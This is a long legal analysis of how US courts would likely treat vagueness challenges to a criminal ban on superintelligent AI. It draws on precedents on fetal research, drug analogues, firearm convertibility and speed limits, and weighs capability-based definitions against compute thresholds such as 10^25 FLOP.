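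The lawyer worked mainly with European rules and expected an AI ban to rely on fines, which would lead companies to have lawyers look for gray areas, as they do to avoid taxes. The post therefore presents precision as a way to stop clever defendants from escaping, whereas in American constitutional law precision protects the defendant. Both concerns are reasons to draft a ban precisely, but they conflict over the post's other main demand, strict liability, which means punishing people regardless of what they knew or intended. Strict liability would make a ban harder to evade, but it would also remove the mental state requirement that helps some imprecise criminal laws survive vagueness challenges.

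Several replies disputed the post's premise. One reader had mostly seen proposals that limit training compute or the ownership of advanced chips, and the lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad and fitted campaigners' slogans better than the draft proposals. Another reader thought slogans don't need to be precise. Campaigners for the 1994 federal assault weapons ban could use a loose phrase because the statute named specific models and features and limited magazines to ten rounds. The lawyer agreed that campaigners can be brief, as long as they have an answer when a legislator asks exactly what to prohibit.

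A third reader took a different lesson from the same gun law, which was that a clear ban can still cover the wrong things. The law's list was fairly precise, but much of it concerned whether a rifle looked military, and it did not cover more powerful hunting rifles. A clear AI ban could have the same flaw, and a vagueness challenge would not fix it. This reader preferred that governments publish a long list of forbidden activities and then forbid any new way of building superintelligence that the list had missed. That might work as a message from one government to another, backed by the threat of a military strike. But an American criminal statute written this way would closely resemble the Armed Career Criminal Act, with specific examples followed by a catch-all, and a defense lawyer would cite *Johnson* against it.

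One reader who had worked in Tokyo defended unclear lines. By this reader's account, Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its boundaries ambiguous and acts against companies that follow the text of a rule while defeating its purpose. It reduces the uncertainty by publishing answers to companies' questions, but it won't be bound by an answer that someone exploits in bad faith. An AI regulator could do the same. The system depends on companies trusting the officials, whom the reader described as highly professional. American courts do not let a criminal law depend on that trust. In *Kolender*, the Supreme Court required the legislature to give the police a standard, however sensible a particular officer might be.

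One suggestion was to reverse the definition and treat every system as AGI unless it is a "verifiably incapable system". A system could qualify if it was trained only on narrow data, such as protein structures, or if a central authority approved it. One critic replied that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would include a glass of tap water, since nobody could verify that the water contained no nuclear material. This objection is weaker in a vagueness challenge. If Congress listed the permitted systems precisely, a developer could check the list before starting work, so the law would be clear even though it banned a great deal of harmless software. But the word "verifiably" would make the law unclear unless the statute also stated what a developer had to show.

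## How courts have treated other criminal laws with technical terms

In *Connally*, the Supreme Court accepted that a criminal law may use technical words if the people it governs know what the words mean. Legislators have since used terms from medicine, chemistry and gunsmithing in criminal laws, and defendants have argued that even specialists disagree about what the terms mean. Federal judges sided with doctors who challenged bans on research, but they have almost always ruled against drug sellers and have disagreed with one another about gun laws.

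### Bans on research

After the Supreme Court recognized a right to abortion in 1973, many states made it a crime to experiment on fetuses or on tissue from abortions. Federal courts struck down four of these laws between 1986 and 2000, each time because doctors could not reliably tell an experiment from ordinary care.

Louisiana forbade anyone to experiment on an "unborn child", or on a child born as the result of an abortion, unless the experiment was therapeutic for that child. In *Margaret S. v. Edwards* (1986), the Fifth Circuit relied on an expert who testified that every standard medical test began as an experiment and became standard gradually, as doctors watched the results and adjusted the technique. He said that some procedures were plainly tests and others plainly experiments, but a broad range in the middle were both. Louisiana offered no contrary evidence, and the court held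 that the law "simply has no core".

That holding goes further than the testimony, which included clear cases at both ends. One judge on the panel, who would have struck the law down on other grounds, thought it clearly covered general medical research on fetal remains. He thought the expert's real objection was that a ban would hold back new treatments, which is a complaint about policy. AI companies would get the same reply if they argued that the Sanders-Casar bill's clause on systems that "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research would forbid useful tools. *Margaret S.* would help them only if they showed that their own engineers could not tell which tools the clause covers.

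Illinois made it a misdemeanor to "experiment upon a fetus" unless the experiment was therapeutic to it. Fertility doctors challenged the law before Judge Ann Williams in *Lifchez v. Hartigan* (1990) and identified four meanings of "experiment" in medicine: pure research with no benefit to the subject, a procedure too new to have a predictable outcome, a standard technique that a clinic is performing for the first time, or any treatment from which a doctor learns something for the next patient. The bill's sponsor had insisted that the word was clear and cited a dictionary, but his definition included both a test "to demonstrate a known truth" and a test of something "previously untried", which are nearly opposites.

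Williams used amniocentesis to explain the difficulty. In this procedure, a doctor tests some of the fluid around a fetus for genetic disorders. Shortly before Illinois first passed its abortion law in 1975, most definitions would have classed it as experimental. By 1985 it was routine, and the sponsor assured a colleague that the ban did not cover it. Williams asked whether a procedure stops being experimental the fifth time someone performs it or the five-thousandth. She concluded that a law is too vague if something it once made a crime can become legal simply because time has passed.

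Taken literally, that rule is too broad. Selling a new medicine becomes legal on the day regulators approve it, and nobody finds the law unclear. In Illinois, no such event marked the change. A capability definition could have the same defect in reverse, because a lawful model could become illegal when someone found a better way to elicit its abilities, without any published notice to its owner.

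A Utah law provided that "live unborn children may not be used for experimentation", though doctors could test for genetic defects. A violation was a felony regardless of what the doctor knew or intended. In *Jane L. v. Bangerter* (1995), Chief Judge Stephanie Seymour found at least three workable meanings of "experimentation" and held the ban void for vagueness. One doctor who had developed a treatment for a fatal fetal abnormality was reluctant to testify about it because he could not tell whether the treatment had been a crime.

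The trial judge in Utah had tried to save the law by limiting it to procedures that offered no benefit to mother or child. Seymour wrote that the trial judge had rewritten the statute by picking one definition from several. The government would face the same objection if it asked a court to read "human" in a superintelligence ban as "the best human expert". The trial judge's version was also unclear, since a woman might lose a pregnancy through a procedure but learn something that helped with the next one, and it didn't settle whether that was a "benefit". The Supreme Court reversed another part of the decision in 1996, on a question unrelated to experimentation.

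Arizona's more detailed law forbade anyone to "knowingly" use tissue from an induced abortion for "medical experimentation" or "investigation", with exceptions for "routine pathological examinations" and for diagnosing a condition that had led to the abortion. Doctors sued, along with Parkinson's patients who wanted fetal tissue transplants. In *Forbes v. Napolitano* (2001), Judge Mary Schroeder found the terms "experimentation", "investigation" and "routine" too ambiguous. The word "knowingly" did not resolve the ambiguity, because a doctor might knowingly run a test that he considered treatment and a prosecutor considered research.

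Arizona argued that doctors could stay safe by never using the tissue. Schroeder answered that the exceptions allowed doctors to use it but did not specify when. Arizona also pointed out that its doctors agreed about which procedures they would avoid. She replied that this showed only how much risk of prosecution they were willing to run. AI companies might well agree to stay far below any plausible line, but on her reasoning the government could not cite their caution as proof that the line was clear. In 2016, Arizona passed a law meant to make the ruling obsolete, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Forbes v. Napolitano*.

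The Supreme Court had already considered a similar medical judgment in *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979). Pennsylvania required doctors performing abortions to try to save the fetus if it was viable, or if there was "sufficient reason to believe" it might be. Viability is the ability to survive outside the womb, so this was a kind of capability definition. Doctors had to estimate that ability from indirect signs such as weight and age. The Court held the provision void for vagueness because it was unclear whether the doctor's own judgment was decisive, or what "may be viable" added to "viable". The law also punished honest mistakes on a question about which experts would often disagree. A developer judging whether a model could disempower humanity would have even less evidence, although the Sanders-Casar bill's recklessness requirement would protect developers who made honest mistakes better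 than Pennsylvania's law protected doctors.

These cases are weaker as precedents for AI because they all involved medical care connected with a right that the Constitution then protected, and courts demand more precision when such a right is at stake. The Supreme Court ended federal protection for abortion in 2022, and nobody has a comparable right to train a model unless judges decide that training is speech. But Schroeder also wrote that an arbitrary loss of liberty violates due process regardless of what conduct a criminal law targets. A judge could therefore give the fetal research cases less weight but still consider them.

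### Bans on similar chemicals

Chemists used to avoid federal drug laws by slightly altering a banned molecule. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. It treats a drug intended for human consumption as a banned one if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on the two strictest federal lists. The drug must also have a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The text joins these conditions with "or", but the Justice Department has conceded that it must prove both structure and effect.

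Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up". He labeled some of the powder as free of certain controlled drugs and their analogues. The trial judge did not tell jurors that McFadden had to know the powders were controlled, and they convicted him. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the jury instructions were incomplete and sent the case back.

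Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion gave prosecutors two ways to prove knowledge. They can show that a defendant knew federal drug law controlled the substance, even if he had no idea what it was. Or they can show that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. Chief Justice John Roberts objected to a related statement in the opinion, that knowing a drug's identity is enough. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

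McFadden argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless prosecutors had to prove he knew about the chemical structure and effects. Thomas answered that the existing knowledge requirement already reduced any vagueness. He added that if "substantially similar" were indeterminate, McFadden's stricter requirement "would do nothing to cure that infirmity". The Eighth Circuit has since read *McFadden* as a ruling that the Act is not vague, which gives a lot of weight to a fallback argument. Thomas's added remark would count against a superintelligence ban, because a jury could have proof that a developer knew every test result and still not know what "exceeds human cognitive performance" means.

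#### How judges gave "substantially similar" a meaning

Lower courts have decided what counts as similar by comparing particular drugs. In *United States v. Roberts* (2004), the Second Circuit considered 1,4-butanediol, a chemical that differs from the banned sedative GHB by two atoms and turns into GHB when swallowed. A trial judge had dismissed the charges for vagueness, but the appeals court held that the Act was clear enough as applied to this chemical. The court declined to say that a two-atom difference would always be small enough, because in some molecules it might be critical.

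The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Galecki* (2023) contains the most detailed treatment. Benjamin Galecki and Charles Ritchie sold "spice", which they described as potpourri and people smoked to get high. Its active ingredient was XLR-11, which prosecutors compared with JWH-018, a listed drug. The government's expert testified that the two molecules shared a core with the same atoms in the same places. XLR-11 had an extra fluorine atom and a different group of atoms at one end. The court asked whether those differences changed the drug's relevant characteristics. The expert testified that they did not, except that the fluorine kept the drug in the body longer.

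The judges also relied on the requirement of a similar effect. A small change in structure can make a drug stop working, which chemists call an "activity cliff". Since prosecutors had to compare both structure and effect with JWH-018, a molecule that lost its effect this way would fall outside the Act however similar its diagram looked. Each requirement therefore narrowed the other. In the Sanders-Casar definition, the two tests, exceeding humans and being able to destroy or disempower humanity, are alternatives, so neither narrows the other. A bill that required both would cover fewer systems and would be easier to defend.

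The case also shows that companies that rely on expert advice may be unable to have those experts testify at trial. Galecki and Ritchie wanted to call a lawyer and a chemist to testify that they had told the defendants XLR-11 was not an analogue. Both advisers intended to invoke their right against self-incrimination, prosecutors refused them immunity, and the jury never heard from them. The trial judge sentenced each defendant to 20 years, the same as the maximum in the Sanders-Casar bill, but the appeals court reversed some of their other convictions and ordered a new sentencing.

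#### The Analogue Act after Johnson

Defendants soon argued that "substantially similar" was no clearer than the words the Supreme Court had struck down in *Johnson*. Justin Larson, who was serving a life sentence for selling an analogue that killed someone, argued this before the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Larson* (2018). The court replied that the law in *Johnson* made judges assess an imagined crime, whereas a jury in an analogue case compares the "real-world chemical structures" of two substances. But Larson had not raised the point at trial, so the court only checked for obvious error. It left open whether the Act might be void as written, and its unpublished opinion does not bind later panels.

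Other courts have been firmer. In urging the Supreme Court not to hear Galecki and Ritchie's appeal, Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano (2024) wrote in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that appeals courts had uniformly rejected vagueness challenges to the Act, and cited decisions from seven circuits besides the Ninth. On the other side, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) argued in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the courts had made the Act vaguer by disagreeing about how to measure similarity.

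Neil Gorsuch has also expressed doubts. In *United States v. Makkar* (2015), he wrote as an appeals court judge that the meaning of substantial similarity in structure or effect was "an open question". He did not need to answer it because the defendants had not challenged the Act for vagueness. His later opinions in *Dimaya* and *Davis* suggest that he would take such a challenge seriously.

The comparison in *Larson* helps defenders of a superintelligence ban less than it appears to, because it involves two substances that can each be examined. A chemist can buy a sample of JWH-018, draw its structure and test its effect on a receptor. A superintelligence ban would compare an AI system with "human cognitive performance", which is not a specific thing that anyone can obtain and test. Congress could follow the Analogue Act more closely by naming a particular model and banning anything substantially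 more capable, but the law would then need a way to measure capability.

### Bans on guns by name, feature or convertibility

Guns are closer to software in that owners can modify them. Gun laws also include a phrase that closely resembles "easily be modified" in the September 3 summary of the Sanders-Casar bill.

Columbus, Ohio, banned dozens of firearms by maker and model, along with other models by the same maker that had the same "action design" and only "slight modifications or enhancements". In *Springfield Armory v. City of Columbus* (1994), the Sixth Circuit struck the ordinance down. A buyer could not tell by looking at a rifle whether its designers had started from a listed model, and the ordinance did not explain how much change was slight. The city had named its comparison objects as precisely as the Analogue Act does, but it had not said which similarities mattered. A ban on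 a named AI model and its "slight modifications" would have the same problem, because the developers of a new model may know which parts they reused but a customer usually would not.

New York City instead banned guns by description, covering semiautomatic rifles and shotguns with features such as a folding stock, a bayonet mount or a conspicuously protruding pistol grip. The law also covered parts meant to "readily convert" an ordinary gun into a forbidden one. Gun owners and clubs sued before the city had prosecuted any of them, and in *Richmond Boro Gun Club v. City of New York* (1996), the Second Circuit rejected their vagueness claim. People who challenged a law in advance, with no free speech interest at stake, generally had to show that it was unclear in every application, which is difficult when the law names features as specific as a bayonet mount.

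The same court considered convertibility again in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Cuomo* (2015), four months after *Johnson*. New York had banned magazines that hold more than ten rounds or "can be readily restored or converted" to do so. The challengers argued that whether someone can readily convert a magazine depends on his skill, knowledge and tools. The judges upheld the phrase because similar words had been in gun laws for years, including the 1994 federal assault weapons ban, and because an owner's uncertainty about his own magazine was not enough to invalidate the law for everyone. They left defendants free to raise the point if the state prosecuted a doubtful case.

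Judges in other cases have spelled out what "readily" involves. In 2006 the Sixth Circuit considered the time, skill, tools, parts and money needed to restore a rifle to automatic fire when it decided whether the owner could do so readily. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court interpreted a federal definition of weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the definition covered at least some kits for building guns at home, including one that a beginner had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. The Court left kits that need much more work for later cases. *VanDerStok* was about what Congress meant, not about vagueness, but the result suggests that the justices thought "readily" had a usable meaning.

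These decisions make the modification clause easier to defend. "Easily" is no vaguer than "readily", and a judge could apply the same factors, substituting rented computing time for gun parts.

The only uncertainty in the New York law was how much work counted as "readily", because an altered magazine either takes an eleventh round or does not. In the summary's clause, the forbidden abilities are also uncertain, so a jury would have to decide how easy the modification was without an agreed test for whether it had worked. This objection would be much weaker if Congress attached "easily modified" to something specific, such as a model's ability to copy itself to another computer without help.

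### What the surviving laws have in common

No single feature decided these cases. Courts struck down the Arizona and Illinois laws even though both required knowledge or intent, and the Columbus law even though it named the guns to be used for comparison. Under the laws that survived, experts may disagree about the answer, but they know what to examine. Someone could usually settle a dispute by examining the object in question, whether by drawing a molecule or by counting cartridges.

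A knowledge requirement works best when the law defines its subject by a measurable feature. In *McFadden*, Justice Thomas contrasted the drug laws with a firearms statute that defined its subject by physical features such as the length of a barrel. A person can know how long a barrel is, but it is much less obvious what they would need to know about a model to know that it exceeds humans in most domains.

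The defendants' conduct seems to have mattered too, although judges put this less directly. Galecki and Ritchie kept secret storage units and charged about 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri. The Ninth Circuit thought that people who knowingly sell powerful drugs can hardly complain that the legal line is complicated. By contrast, the doctors in the research cases were trying to treat patients. A leading AI laboratory would probably seem more respectable than a spice dealer, but some laboratories have said openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", a statement that a prosecutor would quote in court.

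### Do AI researchers agree on what the words mean?

When Congress was considering the Analogue Act, the American Chemical Society assured it that the phrase "substantially similar" chemical structure was "meaningful to scientists". Prelogar and her colleagues relied on that assurance almost forty years later. A similar statement from computer scientists would help a good deal in defending a superintelligence ban against a vagueness challenge, if they could honestly make one.

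Legislators have not agreed on a definition of even the broader term "artificial intelligence". Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reviewed 100 legal definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a basic calculator, and another third had no definition. He also found no universal definition of intelligence. In 2007, two researchers collected 71 definitions and used them to write a new one.

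*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws, also assumes that no single definition of AI is correct. It traces nearly all legal definitions to four families. The oldest American family comes from a 2018 defense act, which gives five alternative definitions, including a system that solves tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning". The handbook concludes that the act's drafters preferred comprehensiveness to precision. That was a reasonable choice for a law that helped the Pentagon organize its budget, since nobody risked prison over how the definition was read.

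*Connally* makes an exception for words that people in the trade understand, though legislators can misuse a term that engineers use consistently. Engineers do not seem to use "artificial general intelligence" consistently. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which makes the test partly economic. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive abilities. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who use the term wrongly believe they agree. Even OpenAI and Microsoft, whose rights under their contract depended on whether AGI had arrived, agreed in October 2025 that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement that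 it had.

"Superintelligence" may be the more settled word. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition, refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Although these descriptions come from different decades and different kinds of writer, they all describe a large margin over people in nearly everything. Good's description and the 2025 statement also specify which humans to compare against, since a machine that outperforms everyone outperforms the best.

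The government could offer this usage as the word's trade meaning. But the introduced Sanders-Casar bill has its own, looser definition, which requires only "most" domains or tasks and sets no margin, and courts normally follow Congress's definition of a word. An engineer who knew Bostrom's book well might therefore conclude that his system was far from superintelligent while the statute made it a crime. To restore the researchers' meaning, a judge would have to replace "most" with "virtually all", and in *Jane L.* Seymour did not allow a judge to rewrite a statute that way. The sponsors could avoid the problem by adopting the stricter wording themselves, but they might not want to, because the ban would then apply only to systems much more powerful than the ones they hope to stop.

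"Cognitive performance" has a longer scientific history than either AI term. Psychologists measure it with standardized tests and report how a person did compared with others of the same age. Hendrycks and his co-authors took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities are related, and weighted them equally. Because they had fixed the abilities, the weights and the comparison person, they could score actual models, and they gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest, just under 60 percent. Another team could defend different weights, and psychologists designed the underlying tests for people, not machines. But the exercise shows that "cognitive performance" can have a definite meaning if someone makes those choices in advance and writes them down. The Sanders-Casar definition, as Stan and Cappelletti report it, uses the phrase without specifying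 abilities, weights or a comparison person.

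## Compute thresholds

Congress could avoid comparing machines with people by making it a crime to train any model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations, regardless of what the model can do. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would use a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Governments have so far used compute thresholds mainly to decide which developers must file reports and safety plans. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California and New York use the same figure in their safety disclosure laws, and so does the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, according to Legisletter. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. Since August 2, 2026, EU officials have been able to fine developers who neglect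 their duties, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

### The number at trial

Under a law against knowingly training a model with more than 10^25 operations, prosecutors would have to prove each element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt: that the defendant trained the model, that the training took more than 10^25 operations, and that the defendant knew the total was over the limit. Jurors would not have to decide which humans to compare the model with, or in which domains.

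Montana's speed limits show how a numerical threshold can reduce vagueness. In the late 1990s the state had no numerical limit for cars in daytime, and drivers had to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and proper". An officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour but gave no opinion on what speed would have been legal. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck the rule down for vagueness, and the legislature set a limit of 75 the next year. Courts in other states have upheld similar wording, so judges can disagree about whether "reasonable and proper" is too vague, a dispute that a limit of 75 avoids.

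A compute threshold gives notice in much the same way. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out that a developer can estimate training compute before a run and that others can verify it afterwards. The developer chooses the model size and the amount of data, and has to budget for chips anyway. During the run it can track the total, like a driver watching a speedometer, and stop at 9.9 × 10^24 operations. Investigators can later check that total against the company's chip and cloud records. Two prosecutors using the same records and counting rule should reach nearly the same total, which addresses most of the concern in *Kolender* about enforcement without a standard.

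People other than the developer know much less about a model's training compute. Someone who downloads a model can see how many parameters it has, but the file does not show how much data the developer used. Under EU rules, a company that modifies another firm's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for the most powerful models is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A criminal law that also punished possession would need a similar provision, perhaps a public list of models above the threshold.

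### Estimating the operations

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives a rule of thumb for large language models of the standard design:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The factor of six is approximately the number of operations training requires per parameter for each token. About two are needed to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

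Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 4 percent below the 10^25 threshold. The developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. This takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, 2 percent above the threshold.

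The guidelines also allow a developer to estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and running at half that speed, would finish the first stage of the example in about 22 days. If they had actually averaged 53 percent of peak over those days, the first stage alone would have exceeded 10^25 operations. A developer planning to work this close to the limit would need good records.

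The developer in the example has broken the law if reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, but not if only the first stage, pretraining, counts. A statute that banned models "trained using" more than 10^25 operations would allow either reading. *The role of compute thresholds* reports that the field has no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. A defense lawyer would argue that this usage is the trade meaning that *Connally* allows courts to consider. The prosecutor would reply that reinforcement learning is training in the ordinary sense of the word.

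The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Chapman v. United States* (1991). Federal law set a five-year minimum sentence for selling a gram or more of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. Richard Chapman and two other men had sold 1,000 doses on blotter paper. The drug alone weighed about 50 milligrams, but with the paper it weighed 5.7 grams. The meaning of "gram" was clear, but the minimum applied only if the paper counted toward the weight. Seven of the nine justices held that it did. The Court treated the dispute as an ordinary question of interpretation and rejected the argument that the statute was vague.

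A court would probably treat "trained using" the same way, because either reading produces a definite total. But *Chapman*, like *Johnson*, concerned only the length of a sentence, and a judge might expect Congress to be clearer when defining the crime itself.

### What existing laws count

Congress could settle most of this by listing the operations that count. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026, uses the same words. Later training can therefore put a model over the threshold even if the original run did not, as the law firm summary Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*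 (2026) warns. Under this wording, the example model would exceed a threshold of 10^25.

Both laws also cover a developer who has started a run and "intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. A criminal statute with this language would apply from the first day of such a run, and the company's training plan would be the main evidence.

The European Commission gives much more detail. Its general rule for models near the 10^25 threshold is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and leave out.

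| Does it count? | SB 53 and RAISE | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data | No specific rule | Yes, including discarded samples, unless the data is public |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No specific rule | No |
| Training earlier models that the developer reuses or merges | Yes for the original run of a modified model; no specific rule for merging | Yes |
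| Training a separate model to grade answers | No specific rule | No |
| Failed experiments | No specific rule | No, if only the researchers learned from them |
| Low-precision arithmetic | No specific rule | Yes, each operation counts as one |

A defense lawyer trying to spare a client a fine or prison would look to the rows where the American laws have no specific rule. One example is synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Writing a trillion tokens with a 200-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, because writing requires only the prediction step. The EU guidelines count all of that compute even if the developer keeps only the best tenth of the text. SB 53 does not specify whether any of it belongs to "the original training run".

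Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under the EU guidelines, the compute spent training the stronger model does not count toward the new model's total. New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model, regardless of how much compute they used themselves, but the 2026 amendment removed that clause, as Cooley notes. A criminal ban with the EU's exclusion would let a company build a small and very capable model cheaply, though training the stronger model would itself be a crime unless someone had finished it before the ban or trained it abroad.

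Developers sometimes train a second model to score the first one's answers during reinforcement learning. If more than a third of the 6 × 10^23 operations in the example went into training this grading model, the total under the EU rule would fall back below 10^25. The developer would have a harder time leaving out that compute under SB 53, because the law counts computing "for" reinforcement learning.

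Even the EU's list leaves gaps. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, uses another 10^23 to make each of two variants, and averages the variants' parameters into one model. Under the guidelines, the company must include the compute behind both variants, but it is unclear whether to count the shared base once or twice. The total is 9.2 × 10^24 if the base is counted once and 1.82 × 10^25 if it is counted twice. Counting it once is sensible because the company did the work only once, but a prison sentence should not depend on whether a judge agrees.

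Precision is easier to settle. Chips work faster with short, rough numbers than with long, exact ones, but the guidelines count both kinds of operation equally. SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations" without mentioning precision, which suggests the same rule. A statute that named only floating-point operations would give developers a reason to train with integers where they could. Precision also affects the hardware estimate, because an H100's peak speed roughly doubles with 8-bit numbers. An investigator who used the wrong peak speed could be off by a factor of two.

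The European Commission says that a complete list of what counts toward a compute threshold is infeasible because training methods change too fast, and it reserves the right to revise its exclusions. That flexibility is reasonable where officials and companies can discuss a doubtful count before anyone pays a fine. A criminal statute would be safer from a vagueness challenge if it counted only the operations Congress had listed. Developers would find some way around such a list, but they would know in advance what it covered.

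#### Close to the line

The guidelines accept any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is far wider than the gap between 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.02 × 10^25, so an honest developer could report either. The formula is also approximate because it omits the operations that compare the tokens in a passage with one another, which the guidelines treat as negligible in large models. By the fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws, which the guidelines cite, those operations would add roughly 5 percent for a typical 200-billion-parameter model reading 8,000 tokens at a time. Five percent rarely matters, but here it would put pretraining alone above 10^25.

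A prosecutor would answer that the developer chose to work so near the limit. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a truck carrying a flammable chemical had exploded in the Holland Tunnel, and its owner argued that a rule requiring drivers to avoid tunnels "so far as practicable" was too vague. The Supreme Court disagreed, writing that someone who deliberately goes "perilously close" to forbidden conduct may fairly bear the risk of crossing the line. A developer who planned for 7.6 × 10^24 would stay under 10^25 even if the true count were 30 percent higher.

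Schroeder rejected a similar argument in *Forbes*, but the doctors in that case could not tell how close they were to violating the statute. An AI developer can calculate how close it is to a compute threshold, provided the statute specifies what to count.

### When the number stops tracking ability

A clear limit on compute can still ban the wrong models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for its risks. Compute becomes a worse proxy for capabilities as training methods improve. Research from 2024 or earlier, cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, estimated that better algorithms for language models were equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take half as much in nine months and about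 6 × 10^23 FLOP in three years, far below the limit in a ban set at 10^25.

Improvements made after pretraining add to the problem. Fine-tuning a model and teaching it to use tools can raise its abilities with a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining. Developers can also often improve a finished model's answers without further training by letting it work longer on each question.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as chips get cheaper and training runs grow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. A pause at 10^25 in the United States would likewise stop work on many models that nobody considers close to superintelligence,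 while a more efficient and more dangerous model could stay below the threshold.

None of this makes the threshold vague. A company can tell from its operation count whether the law forbids its model, even if the law forbids a harmless model that took 1.1 × 10^25 operations and allows a dangerous one that took 10^24. Courts use a separate and much more lenient test for whether a legal line makes sense, which requires only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. The LSD statute passed that test as well in *Chapman*, even though the same 1,000 doses would bring a longer sentence on heavier paper. In 1993 the Sentencing Commission reduced this disparity in its guidelines by giving each dose a standard weight, but Congress did not change the statute, so the paper's weight still counted toward the minimum sentence.

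#### Supercomputers and MTOPS

American export rules for supercomputers show how quickly a technical limit can go out of date. In the 1990s and early 2000s, companies needed a license to export computers above a certain speed to some countries. Regulators measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls* (1998), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, explained that MTOPS described a machine's theoretical speed rather than its performance on a particular task.

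The limit for more restricted countries rose almost sevenfold in 15 months. In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set it at 28,000 MTOPS and set the limit for less restricted countries at 45,000. Within months the bureau had raised the stricter limit to 85,000, partly because buyers could get similar power by linking ordinary personal computers (Bureau of Export Administration, 2001). In January 2002 the president announced a limit of 190,000 for countries such as China, India and Russia, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

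Raising the MTOPS threshold did not make the export controls effective. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had already called the system ineffective because it controlled single machines and could not stop a country from linking many weaker ones. GAO later testified to Congress that MTOPS was "an outdated and invalid means" of deciding which computers needed a license. A Pentagon report of February 2001 found that controls once aimed at the most powerful supercomputers now restricted low- and midrange servers. It recommended dropping limits based only on processing power, according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001). The government switched to a different measure of speed with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) removed the last references to MTOPS.

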